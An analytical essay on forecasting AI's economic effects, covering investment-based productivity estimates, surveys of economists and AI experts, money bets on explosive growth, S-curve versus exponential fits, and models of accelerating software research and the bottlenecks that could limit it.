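Wachter and Wachter instead ask how productive AI would have to become to justify what technology companies are spending. In 2022, the five largest investors spent $155 billion. If that just offset the loss of a quarter of their equipment's value each year, the equipment was worth $620 billion. From 2024 to 2027, they are on course to spend about $2,450 billion.

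In the model, companies want capital in proportion to their productivity. If productivity rises 2.7-fold, they want about $1,670 billion of equipment, which means buying an additional $1,050 billion. Replacing what wears out over the four years costs another $1,400 billion, for a total of $2,450 billion. The investment therefore roughly breaks even at a 2.7-fold rise in productivity.

Three quarters of the spending in this calculation is from 2026 and 2027 and was still a forecast or an estimate in June. Even if spending in 2027 only matched 2026, the required increase would still be 2.4-fold.

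The 2.7-fold increase applies only to the AI sector, which started at about 3 percent of the economy, so by itself it would raise GDP by about 5 percent by 2030. Wachter and Wachter then assume a 50 percent chance of another boom of the same size in each of two years.

| Additional booms | Assumed probability | GDP gain from AI by 2030 | AI sector's share of output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 25% | 5% | 8% |
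| One | 50% | 20% | 19% |
| Two | 25% | 58% | 39% |

They call the last case a "singularity", although output remains finite. A 50 percent chance represents the greatest possible uncertainty about whether a boom will happen. The probabilities are not estimates, so only the first row comes mainly from investment data.

Their abstract also gives expected long-term growth of about 7 percent a year. According to the Wachter and Wachter slides, this is growth of the AI sector, not of GDP. If that sector made up 8 percent of the economy, it would add only about half a percentage point to GDP growth at first. The 7 percent is inferred from share prices, on the reasoning that dividends must grow fast to justify today's low dividend yield. But American companies also return a lot of money to shareholders by buying back shares, so the figure probably overstates the growth that investors expect.

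Investment shows what managers believe, and they can all be wrong, as telecommunications companies were when they laid too much fibre-optic cable in the 1990s. Companies in a race may also overinvest because each hopes to win most of the market. Wachter and Wachter checked this by treating each company as the only survivor. The required productivity increase then ranges from 2-fold for Amazon to 6-fold for Oracle, so a race alone wouldn't explain the spending. The calculation still assumes that each company is right about how much AI its customers will want.

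The model also adds the AI sector's output to the rest of the economy at a fixed price. If weak links elsewhere limit how much of that output customers can use, its price will fall as supply grows, and AI will add less to GDP than the model predicts. Wachter and Wachter say the boom is "in investment data, but not yet in productivity data." They expect a delay because new equipment takes time to raise output, but an investment bubble would look the same at this stage.

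Their model also gives a reason not to rely on interest rates. If investors are fairly cautious, the possibility of further booms raises the safe real rate by only about half a percentage point, because uncertainty about AI makes people want safe assets even though they expect to be richer.

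## What experts forecast and what they will bet

Interest rates and share prices depend on much besides expected growth, so asking people what they expect is more direct. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has done this several times. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Superforecasters are people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics.

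The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took respondents eight hours on average. They put probabilities on three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can handle almost all of the jobs that take five days. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and AI researchers finish in months or days what used to take years. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person.

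Experts, superforecasters and the public expect similar progress in AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's results summary, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, reports that economists give moderate or rapid progress a 61 percent chance, AI experts 62 percent, the public 59 percent and superforecasters 55 percent. Economists give the rapid scenario alone 14 percent.

Respondents then forecast US growth, both overall and for each scenario.

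| Median forecast of yearly GDP growth | 2025–29 | 2025–29 if AI progress is rapid | 2045–49 | 2045–49 if AI progress is rapid (10th to 90th percentile) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% (1.0–7.0%) |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% (2.3–9.3%) |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% (1.0–7.0%) |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% (2.5–7.1%) |

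The last column is the most surprising. By the late 2040s in the rapid scenario, machines have been better than people at most tasks for about 15 years, yet the median economist expects growth of only 3.5 percent. The last decade in which the US economy grew faster than that was 1992–2001. In their written reasons, economists pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also cited shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population, trade wars, and the lack of precedent for sustained double-digit growth in a developed economy. Some thought rapid AI progress could lower GDP by causing unrest or war, or by leading many people to stop working.

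A median can hide a real chance of explosive growth. Someone who sees a 10 percent chance of 30 percent growth, and otherwise expects 2 percent, has a median forecast of 2 percent and an average of 4.8 percent. The higher percentiles are therefore more informative. Even if AI progress is rapid, the median economist gives growth above 7 percent no more than a one-in-ten chance. AI experts allow for faster growth. When Karger and colleagues pooled AI experts' forecasts for the rapid scenario, the 90th percentile reached 10 percent, the cap they had set to limit the influence of outliers. Some individual forecasts were well above it.

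A later survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, covers all advanced economies. In June and July 2026, its median expert predicted growth of 5 percent in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, with a one-in-ten chance of at least 10 percent.

### Who answered

Only 3 percent of the experts whom Karger and colleagues contacted completed the survey. The institute calls the economists "leading", which somewhat overstates their standing, since only two came from the list of well-known economists and 37 percent of the sample had published in one of the discipline's top five journals. Karger and colleagues reweighted the answers by experience and continent, which made little difference, but reweighting can't correct the bias if people with a particular view of AI were more willing to answer. They paid experts $100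 an hour and offered prizes for the best written reasoning, but no payment depended on how accurate the forecasts were.

Group medians also hide large differences between individuals. Bayesian Investor, a superforecaster who took part, expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, twelve times his group's median (*FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts*, 2026). Karger and colleagues found more disagreement within each group than between groups.

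*Transformative AI Faces an Untransformed Economy* (Pethokoukis, 2026) reports on another of the institute's surveys, from spring 2026. Roughly four in five members of every group expected the world to change little by the end of 2030. The question was about how the world would look, not GDP, so it adds little to the growth forecasts.

The Kent Clark Center, which regularly polls prominent American economists, asked them whether AI would substantially raise the growth of income per person in the United States and Western Europe over the next ten years. Daron Acemoglu answered that the applications needed for this "aren't around yet." Pete Klenow of Stanford wrote that stock market investors seem to think it will. Chad Syverson of Chicago expects substantial gains but thinks early statistics will probably understate them. Karger and colleagues summarise the centre's polling as showing that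 economists agree AI will raise productivity but are uncertain by how much. The answers are hard to use because an economist who expects growth to rise from 2 to 3 percent could call the increase "substantial," and so could one who expects 15 percent growth.

### Insiders in public and in surveys

The gap looks far wider in published forecasts. In a chart from Cunningham's (2025) collection, *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, almost all economists expect AI to add less than 3 percentage points to yearly growth, while AI insiders expect much more, in some cases as much as 30 percent.

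These forecasts measure different things. Acemoglu estimated AI's contribution to total factor productivity, Goldman Sachs estimated extra growth in labour productivity, and Amodei discussed total GDP growth. The forecasts also differ in how likely the outcome is meant to be. Amodei and Aschenbrenner wrote about what might happen, while most economists' figures are central estimates. Even the same person should give a higher figure for the growth that could happen than for the growth they expect.

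Karger and colleagues surveyed research and engineering staff at AI companies instead of collecting public statements, and found a much smaller gap between AI experts and economists. Their median AI expert expects the same growth as the median economist until 2030 and only half a percentage point more by the late 2040s. The sample is small, and nearly half of it works on policy, but the results suggest that the insiders journalists quote most are not typical of people who work on AI. Selection probably explains part of the gap in Cunningham's chart, since researchers who expect 2.5 percent growth have little reason to write essays about it.

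Financial incentives could explain some company leaders' statements, but they are a weaker explanation for survey answers that don't raise money or sell anything. Economists have incentives too, because forecasting 30 percent growth could damage their credibility with colleagues, while forecasting 2 percent almost never would.

### Discussion without agreement

The institute had already tried to get the two sides to persuade each other. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes the institute's 2022 tournament on existential and catastrophic risks, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts and exchanged arguments over four months. Participants could earn rewards for predicting the other group's answers, which gave them a reason to understand its arguments. One question was how likely the world economy was to grow by more than 15 percent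 in a single year before 2100. The median superforecaster started at 5 percent and the median AI expert at 25 percent. By the end, the superforecasters' median had fallen to 2.5 percent, while the AI experts' was still 25 percent.

The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI threatens humanity. Each spent 20 to 80 hours over two months learning to summarise the other side's arguments in a way that side would accept. Their forecasts did not converge either, although this exercise was about risk, not growth.

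In Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), Matt Clancy, the sceptic in the 2023 debate with Besiroglu, thinks the disagreement persists because the arguments on both sides are weak evidence, so people are right not to move far from their starting beliefs. For example, Jones and Tonetti's growth simulations lead to infinite output under some assumptions and to ordinary growth under others, so readers can keep whichever belief they had. Those beliefs come from a lifetime of evidence, almost none of it about AI.

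Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, two people can respond correctly to the same evidence and end up further apart in percentage points. Suppose the superforecaster at 2.5 percent and the AI expert at 25 percent agree that some new evidence is three times as likely if a year of 15 percent growth is coming as if it isn't. The superforecaster should move to 7 percent and the expert to 50 percent. For the superforecaster to reach 50 percent, the evidence would have to be 39 times as likely.

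This account fits Karger and colleagues' results fairly well. Cunningham had argued that forecasters disagree mainly about how capable AI will become. Karger and colleagues separated disagreement about AI progress from disagreement about its economic effects and found that the economic effects matter more. The economists' answers show why. The middle half of them gave the rapid scenario a probability between 7 and 20 percent. If rapid progress means growth of 3.5 percent in the late 2040s, raising its probability from 7 to 20 percent adds only about 0.15 percentage points to expected growth.

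But "starting beliefs" may describe the disagreement without explaining it. An economist may start with a low probability because of a view about bottlenecks, which Coey sees as the source of the dispute. Shenk traces the range of forecasts to three assumptions and argues that we can already test predictions that follow from each. If he is right, better data should bring the groups' forecasts closer together, even though debate has not. Clancy's account also doesn't explain why the superforecasters halved their probability during the tournament, since weak arguments should have left it roughly unchanged.

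### Who has been right so far

Sceptical forecasters have a poor record on AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with about 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Developments that the leaders expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

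Some of the misses were large. In December 2024, the median forecast of more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a famous open mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies reached $100 billion by July. Todd, who is on the institute's expert panel, predicted a score of 32 percent on the FrontierMath test by the end of 2026, but the score was 94 percent by September.

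The record on growth favours the economists, though less decisively. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been none. A forecast of about 2 percent growth has been right for over a century, but the same would be true just before growth accelerated.

AI experts' better record is a reason to trust them more about how soon the rapid scenario might arrive. Karger and colleagues' survey also closed in February, and by November METR estimated that GPT-6 Astra succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person about a working week. The moderate scenario requires more reliability than that, as well as capable robots, but in programming AI is well on the way to it four years ahead of the scenario's date. Yet evidence about AI's capabilities can't settle the dispute about their economic effects. Even if the economists became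 certain of the rapid scenario, their median growth forecast for the late 2040s would rise by only one percentage point.

### A bet on 15 percent

In August 2026, five people bet money on whether AI will cause explosive growth. The fast-growth side wins if US real GDP per person rises by at least 15 percent within a single year by the end of 2033. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms of the three separate bets, all at the same odds.

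| For fast growth | Stake | Against | Stake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| William MacAskill | $10,000 | Benjamin Moll | $40,000 |
| Samuel Albanie | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |
| Tom Cohen | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |
| Total | $60,000 | | $240,000 |

MacAskill is one of the three Forethought researchers who estimated the strength of AI's feedback loops, and Moll is the economist who wrote with Imas about double-digit growth. The bettors compare each quarter's GDP per person with the highest level in any quarter up to a year earlier, so a rebound from a recession doesn't count. They also agreed to count only humans in the population, even if official statistics one day include AI systems.

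The break-even probability is 20 percent, because 0.2 × $240,000 equals 0.8 × $60,000. If the bettors care only about expected winnings, MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen must think the chance is above 20 percent, and Moll and Ho must think it is below. Their estimates could be far from 20 percent, since Moll might well accept the same bet if he thought the chance was 1 percent.

A 15 percent year is half the usual threshold for explosive growth, but it is still a demanding test. In the extreme scenario from Anthropic's model, GDP grows by 15.4 percent in the year to the start of 2030. If the population grew by half a percent in that year, GDP per person would rise by about 14.8 percent, just too little to win. (The terms treat anything between 14.5 and 15.5 percent as a close call, for which the bettors wait for the government's third estimate.)

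People betting against fast growth may still expect a boom. Moll and Imas suggest a baseline of 4 to 5 percent growth, which is more than the median economist in Karger and colleagues' survey expects even with rapid AI progress. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* sides with Moll but considers the disagreement genuine.

### The Barnett bets

Matthew Barnett made two similar bets in 2023, with a higher threshold and a later deadline. The economist Bryan Caplan gives the terms of both in *Explosive Growth Bet*, published on Bet On It. Barnett wins the first, against Ted Sanders, if either world output or world primary energy use exceeds its previous yearly peak by more than 30 percent in any year before 2043. The second, against Caplan, covers only output.

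Barnett staked $1,000 against Sanders's $4,000 and $500 against Caplan's $2,000, so the break-even probability is again 20 percent. The two sets of bettors may still disagree. Growth of 30 percent for the whole world is much harder to reach than 15 percent for one country, but Barnett has about nine more years.

Barnett makes the familiar argument that a workforce of AI systems could expand much faster than a human one. Caplan replies that hundreds of bottlenecks stand in the way, above all political ones. He asks how world output could more than double in a year when building permits can take a decade. Barnett needs growth of only 30 percent, not a doubling, but slow permits would be an obstacle to that too.

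### What the winnings would be worth

Break-even odds reveal a probability only if a dollar is worth the same to a bettor whether they win or lose. In a bet on explosive growth it probably isn't, because the fast-growth side collects when everyone is richer. Let m be the value of an extra dollar in the boom, relative to its value without one. At odds of four to one, the break-even probability becomes

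p = 1 / (1 + 4m)

On a common assumption, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who is twice as rich.

| Bettors' wealth in the boom, compared with no boom | m | Break-even probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same | 1 | 20% |
| 1.5 times | 0.67 | 27% |
| 4 times | 0.25 | 50% |
| 10 times | 0.1 | 71% |

If the boom made both sides ten times as rich, someone who thought it 60 percent likely should refuse to bet on it, and could sensibly bet against it, because they would lose money only when they had plenty. Such bets therefore tend to understate how likely the bettors think explosive growth is. The effect is probably modest for the 2033 bet, since a single year of 15 percent growth would not by itself make anyone ten times as rich.

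Adjusting the stakes for inflation, as the 2026 bettors do, preserves their purchasing power but doesn't solve this problem. Barnett, Sanders and Caplan came closer by setting the stakes in shares of an S&P 500 index fund bought in July 2023. Caplan reasoned that $2,000 would be trivial in 2043 if Barnett were right. If the index rises in proportion to the bettors' wealth, the two effects cancel and the break-even probability returns to 20 percent. But the index could lag far behind output, for instance if the companies that profit most are not in it.

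Winners also have to be able to collect. The Barnett–Caplan bet is cancelled if either man dies, and the 2026 bettors are trusting one another to pay instead of putting the money in escrow. Anyone who thinks explosive growth would bring a serious risk of catastrophe should therefore value the winnings even less. MacAskill's winnings would go to a charity working on AI safety or other existential risks, so their value to him depends on how much such a charity could still do after the boom had begun.

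## What can be inferred from a curve that is still rising

The bets on explosive growth will take years to resolve. Until then, most of the evidence comes from curves that are still rising, and curves that look alike early on can end very differently.

### How an S-curve hides its ceiling

Suppose a technology starts at level 1 and at first doubles every year. It will keep doubling if its growth is exponential, but if it follows an S-curve, its growth rate will fall as it nears a ceiling. When it reaches a tenth of the ceiling, its growth rate will be a tenth lower than at the start.

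| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1 million | Ceiling of 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 32 | 32 | 31 |
| 7 | 128 | 128 | 114 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,023 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 31,728 | 970 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 511,856 | 999 |

After five years the paths differ by about 3 percent, which is less than the error in most measurements of AI. An S-curve falls 10 percent behind the exponential only when it reaches a tenth of its ceiling, and about three years later it is halfway up. Until it reaches that tenth, the data contain almost no information about whether the ceiling is a thousand, a million or far higher.

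METR's time horizons have already led to a dispute of this kind. METR fitted an exponential and placed any bend far in the future. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, and dated the bend to 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. They also consider continued exponential growth plausible and say that data alone cannot rule out either curve.

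An S-curve of this type levels off at twice the height it had reached at the bend. GPT-5 came out two months after the supposed bend with a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, so the fitted ceiling must have been under five hours. By November 2026 the best model's horizon was about a working week. Nguyen and Fithian, who analysed METR's 228 tasks, also redrew the chart with models up to May 2026 and found that the horizon was still rising exponentially.

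The S-curve probably failed because Ge and colleagues fitted the horizon itself instead of its logarithm. Without the logarithm, a 10 percent error for a model with a two-hour horizon is larger than GPT-4's entire horizon, so a few recent models determined the curve's shape.

Their second model is more useful, at least as an explanation. It multiplies two S-curves, one for the underlying language models, which bends in November 2024, and one for their training in step-by-step reasoning, which bends in June 2026. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of many such curves keeps growing until the last one bends, though more slowly each time another levels off. A long exponential record may therefore consist of many S-curves, and it will continue only if new breakthroughs keep arriving. The record can show how often breakthroughs arrived in the past, but not whether another one exists.

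Economic growth could continue for decades before the data show where it is heading. Jones and Tonetti simulate three versions of a future in which automation continues as it has historically. In the first, machines eventually do every task. In the second, 3 percent of tasks always need people. In the third, people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. Growth and income look the same in all three for about 75 years, because permanent human tasks make little difference until machines have taken over nearly everything else. The versions eventually differ in capital's share of income, which rises to 100 percent in the first, falls to zero in the second and stays near 37 percent in the third. In a faster simulation, based on the computer industry, the paths separate within a few decades.

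### Returns that nobody has measured yet

A singularity is even harder to infer from data than a ceiling. Whether A reaches infinity in finite time depends on how fast it improves at every future level. Ord concludes that returns measured over a finite range can neither confirm a singularity nor rule it out.

If the software loop has a growth exponent p of 1.39 and starts at a pace of one doubling every 4.5 months, A rises a thousandfold in 15.5 months. If p then drops to 1, A doubles every nine days from then on and never becomes infinite, even though every earlier measurement pointed to a singularity.

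An observer can also make the opposite error and rule out an explosion that later happens. Suppose p is 0.9 for the first thousandfold improvement. A takes more than five years to get there, and its growth rate falls by half. If a new approach to AI then raises p to 1.39, A reaches infinity less than three years later, even though the observer correctly measured returns below the threshold for the first five years.

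Ord still treats measured returns as evidence, and also suggests tracking how they change and how far the generation time could fall. Measured returns are surely better evidence about the next doubling than about the next thousandfold improvement. A rising growth rate by itself is weak evidence of a singularity, since growth can keep speeding up without ever reaching infinity.

### What a perfect observer could detect

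Telling acceleration from steady growth is easier, and Li and colleagues calculate how much data it requires. In their test, improvements arrive one at a time, and each raises A by the same percentage. The average wait between improvements stays the same if growth is steady and gets shorter with each improvement if growth is accelerating. The observer records the waits for a fixed number of improvements, then decides which case is true, with at most a 5 percent chance of error either way.

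For small improvements, the number needed is approximately

n = (12z²)^(1/3) × ℓ^(−2/3)

Here z is 1.645 for a 5 percent error, and ℓ is the rise in the logarithm of the arrival rate with each improvement, which equals (p − 1) × ln(1 + h) for improvements of size h. After k improvements the log rate has risen by kℓ, and the evidence from the next wait is roughly proportional to (kℓ)². The total evidence over n improvements therefore grows as ℓ²n³. This total has to reach a fixed amount, so n³ is proportional to 1/ℓ².

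With 10 percent improvements and p = 1.39, ℓ is 0.39 × 0.0953 = 0.0372. The formula gives 3.19 × 8.98, or about 29 improvements. Li and colleagues' exact answer is 30, because the formula is exact only in the limit of very small improvements. The 30th improvement arrives after 11.4 months on average, and the whole run-up averages 17.0 months. By then A is 17 times its starting level and improvements are arriving three times as fast as at the start. The time left is 5.6 months on average, and between 4.4 and 6.9 months in 90 percent of cases.

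If growth is steady, the same 30 improvements take 18.6 months to arrive. The test would therefore take longer to indicate steady growth than a singularity would take to occur.

| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Average time to decision | Average time left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
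| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months |

An observer gets much more warning when progress comes in many small steps, because the data accumulate faster. Nobody knows which row describes AI research, where one new training method may matter more than a hundred minor adjustments.

The test is also much easier than any real one:

- The observer knows the starting pace and the exact exponent to look for. If the starting pace is unknown, Li and colleagues expect the test to need about 1.6 times as many improvements, though they haven't proved it. For 10 percent improvements, that means a decision almost 14 months in, with about three months left. If p could be anything above 1, no fixed number is enough, because a sufficiently slight acceleration looks the same as none.
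- Acceleration starts with the first recorded improvement, and the observer decides only once. Checking after every improvement might bring an earlier answer but would also create more chances for a false alarm.
- The exponent never changes, and chips never run short.
- The observer sees every real improvement as soon as it happens.

The last assumption is probably the least realistic. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an internal model, and a day later withdrew three because of a sign error. Li and colleagues use this example to distinguish producing a result from checking it, understanding it and putting it to use. An outsider can count manuscripts or model releases, but those counts don't measure how many improvements speed up research.

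But a company that knows how its own research works has information the ideal observer lacks. It could, for example, compare how quickly the same team makes progress with and without AI. The 11 months is a limit on what can be inferred from one sequence of waiting times, and other evidence might reveal more.

### A date that stays uncertain

Even if an observer knows that a singularity is coming, their predictions of its date don't become more precise relative to the time left. In Li and colleagues' model, the time left always has the same distribution when measured in units of the current average wait.

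| Current average wait for a doubling | Average time left | 90 percent range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4.5 months | 19.0 months | 9.7 to 31.9 months |
| 1 month | 4.2 months | 2.1 to 7.1 months |
| 1 week | 4.2 weeks | 2.1 to 7.1 weeks |

The range gets shorter in calendar time, but its upper end is always 3.3 times its lower end, because the process near the singularity is a sped-up copy of the process at the start. Chance affects the next few improvements as much as it affected the first few, and those next few take up most of the remaining time.

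Suppose a response takes 12 months to prepare and must be ready in time with 95 percent probability. If each improvement is a doubling, preparation has to begin while doublings still take at least 5.6 months on average. In the example they take 4.5 months from the start, so it is already too late to reach that probability. The calculation assumes that the observer knows the model and its exponent. In practice both are uncertain, and learning more about them could still narrow the range.

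### Precedents and mechanisms

A forecaster who can't tell from the curve what will happen next needs other knowledge. One approach is to find similar cases and see how they turned out, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo called the outside view. The inside view starts from the case itself and works through its causes.

Robin Hanson, the economist who modeled history as a sequence of growth modes, uses the first approach in *Outside View of Singularity* (2008). He thinks people trust detailed scenarios too much and forget how quickly errors add up. He grouped the next takeoff with four earlier ones: animal brains, humans, farming and industry. Extending the series, he expected the economy to have a doubling time between a week and a month.

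Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in an exchange that November, collected with Hanson's *Friendliness Factors* (2008). He agreed that past cases are the best guide when there are many of them with similar causes, and that engineers can calculate a moon rocket's path before the first launch because they understand every part precisely. But he thought neither method works for something truly new, where people can at most draw loose conclusions from its causes.

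Yudkowsky's example was Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. In 2008 he saw nothing wrong with extending that trend to 2015. Extending it past the arrival of machines that think a million times faster than human engineers is different, because the engineers' work helps produce the trend. He was confident that progress would then speed up, but he gave no doubling time and allowed that computing might quickly reach its physical limits and stop improving.

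The main weakness of reasoning from mechanism is that it can show growth should rise without showing whether it will rise to 5 percent or 500 percent. Hanson's method produces numbers, but they depend on which cases he groups together. Yudkowsky complained that putting brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI under one heading almost assumes the conclusion. In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, he called the resulting dispute over categories "reference class tennis." Another commenter had grouped the singularity with beliefs that a new world was coming, which had supposedly never come true. That grouping implies that nothing will happen, while Hanson's implies an economy that doubles within weeks.

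Hanson replied that every comparison, including a comparison of causes, ignores some details. He argued that a comparison should be judged by whether the features it keeps have proved useful, and that economists had tested theirs on many cases over decades, whereas Yudkowsky had worked out his own. This is a fair defence of growth theory, but a weaker defence of a forecast based on four transitions. Hanson himself saw a chance of between a quarter and a half that the series would not continue roughly as before.

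Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky has a good record on how AI would develop. Yudkowsky expected programmers to write machine intelligence by hand before anyone could copy human brains into software, and Hanson expected the reverse. Engineers instead built today's leading systems by training them on huge amounts of data. AI Impacts reports that Hanson thought AI was at least a century away and that the current boom seemed no different from earlier ones. That comparison now looks wrong. Yudkowsky later acknowledged that deep learning had advanced much faster, and earlier, than the view he had defended implied.

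Hanson's forecast looks better on another point. In 2008 he gave less than a 1 percent chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, while Yudkowsky seemed to give it more than 10 percent. So far, progress has come from many models built by several competing companies.

The debate between Clancy and Besiroglu suggests that the two methods have to be used together. Besiroglu cites the accelerations brought by farming and industry as precedents. Clancy cites electricity and computers, which left growth at about 2 percent. To decide which class AI belongs to, we have to ask what caused growth in each case. Besiroglu argues that the later technologies never fully replaced human labour, whereas AI might. Clancy answers that people don't usually attribute the earlier accelerations to a sudden influx of intelligence either.

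The mechanism behind growth seems the better guide to which precedents are relevant, and precedents are useful for checking the size of a predicted effect. That still leaves a lot of room for disagreement. If AI automates the vast majority of tasks, Besiroglu puts the chance of explosive growth at 65 percent, while Clancy puts it at 10 to 20 percent.

### Averaging over models

A forecaster can give each model a probability and average the results. For example, they might give a 70 percent chance to steady growth of 2 percent a year, 25 percent to growth of 6 percent and 5 percent to growth of 30 percent. The answer depends heavily on which quantity they average.

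After ten years at those rates, output would be 1.2, 1.8 or 13.8 times today's level. The probability-weighted average is 2.0 times, although the most likely outcome is only 1.2 times. After 30 years, the average is 134 times today's level, and 98 percent of it comes from the model with a 5 percent chance. If one model's output became infinite, the average would be infinite too, however unlikely that model was. Averaging the probabilities of events is therefore safer. In this example, the chance of a year with at least 15 percent growth is 5 percent.

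Dates have a similar problem. Li and colleagues illustrate it with r, the returns to research, which has a published 90 percent range of 0.73 to 2.09. They turn the range into a probability distribution and apply the smooth equation for fully automated software research.

| When the model reaches infinity | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| Within 17.3 months | 37% |
| Later, but within 5 years | 26% |
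| After 5 to 10 years | 6% |
| After more than 10 years | 5% |
| Never | 26% |

The central estimate alone would have given a single date, 16.65 months away. The average date doesn't help either, because values of r barely above 1 produce waits so long that the average is infinite, even if we leave out the cases that never reach infinity.

These probabilities reflect only uncertainty about r. Every version assumes fully automated research with no chip shortage, minimum training time or ceiling. A fuller average would include models with those limits, most of which never reach infinity, so 26 percent is far too low an estimate of the real-world probability of "never". The average should also leave some probability for obstacles that no current model includes.

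New data change how likely each model seems only if the models predict different data. In the historical version, someone who considered Jones and Tonetti's three futures equally likely could watch 75 years of growth figures and still consider them equally likely.

### Which limit comes first

Something must eventually stop any acceleration, so it helps to ask which limit the process would reach first. Suppose the first doubling of software efficiency takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 24 percent less time, as p = 1.39 implies. The first six doublings take 4.5, 3.4, 2.6, 2.0, 1.5 and 1.2 months. The seventh would take 0.9 months, which is impossible if each doubling requires a new model and training takes at least a month. In that case, acceleration would end after about 15 months, with software 64 times as efficient as at the start, and efficiency would double monthly from then on.

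A ceiling on efficiency could also end the acceleration, either before or after training time does. In a simple version of the equation with a ceiling K, the growth rate is proportional to A^0.39 × (1 − A/K), which peaks when A reaches 28 percent of K. If the ceiling were 100 times the starting level, the acceleration would end at 28 times that level, before training time mattered. If it were 1,000 times, the peak would come at 280 times, after training time had already ended the acceleration.

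The growth rate gives little warning of such a ceiling. On an ordinary S-curve the growth rate falls from the beginning, but here it keeps rising until fewer than two doublings remain before the ceiling. With a ceiling of 100, growth at a level of 10 is about 2.2 times as fast as at the start, whereas the loop alone would have made it 2.5 times as fast. A chart would show growth accelerating, and only someone who knew how much the same research effort used to achieve would notice the shortfall.

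| Limit reached first | Effect on growth | Earlier sign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest possible generation time | Stops accelerating | Each pass shortens by less than the one before |
| Ceiling on the technology | Peaks, then falls | The same research effort brings smaller gains |
| Shortage of chips, energy or materials | Slows towards the growth of the scarce input | Its price and share of spending rise |
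| Tasks that only people can do | Slows towards the rate at which people improve | Spending shifts to those tasks |

Ord proposes that AI companies report their generation times, especially for a model's initial training and for the reinforcement learning that follows. This is a good suggestion because a lower limit on training time doesn't show in a capability chart until training times reach it.

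Besiroglu sets three conditions for physical resources. The resource must be vital to the economy, extremely hard to replace even with much better technology, and so scarce that even a huge effort could not increase its supply roughly tenfold. Few materials are likely to meet all three. Time is harder to replace, though Besiroglu expects AI developers to get around many delays by running tests in parallel, for example by launching tens of rocket designs at once instead of one a year.

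Clancy doesn't think any single bottleneck has to pass such a test. Materials might hold back one industry, training data another, and licensing or the growing season a third. Industries without a bottleneck could advance explosively but would shrink as a share of GDP, as in Baumol's cost disease. The sign to watch for would then be prices falling fast in some industries while growth in the whole economy barely rises.
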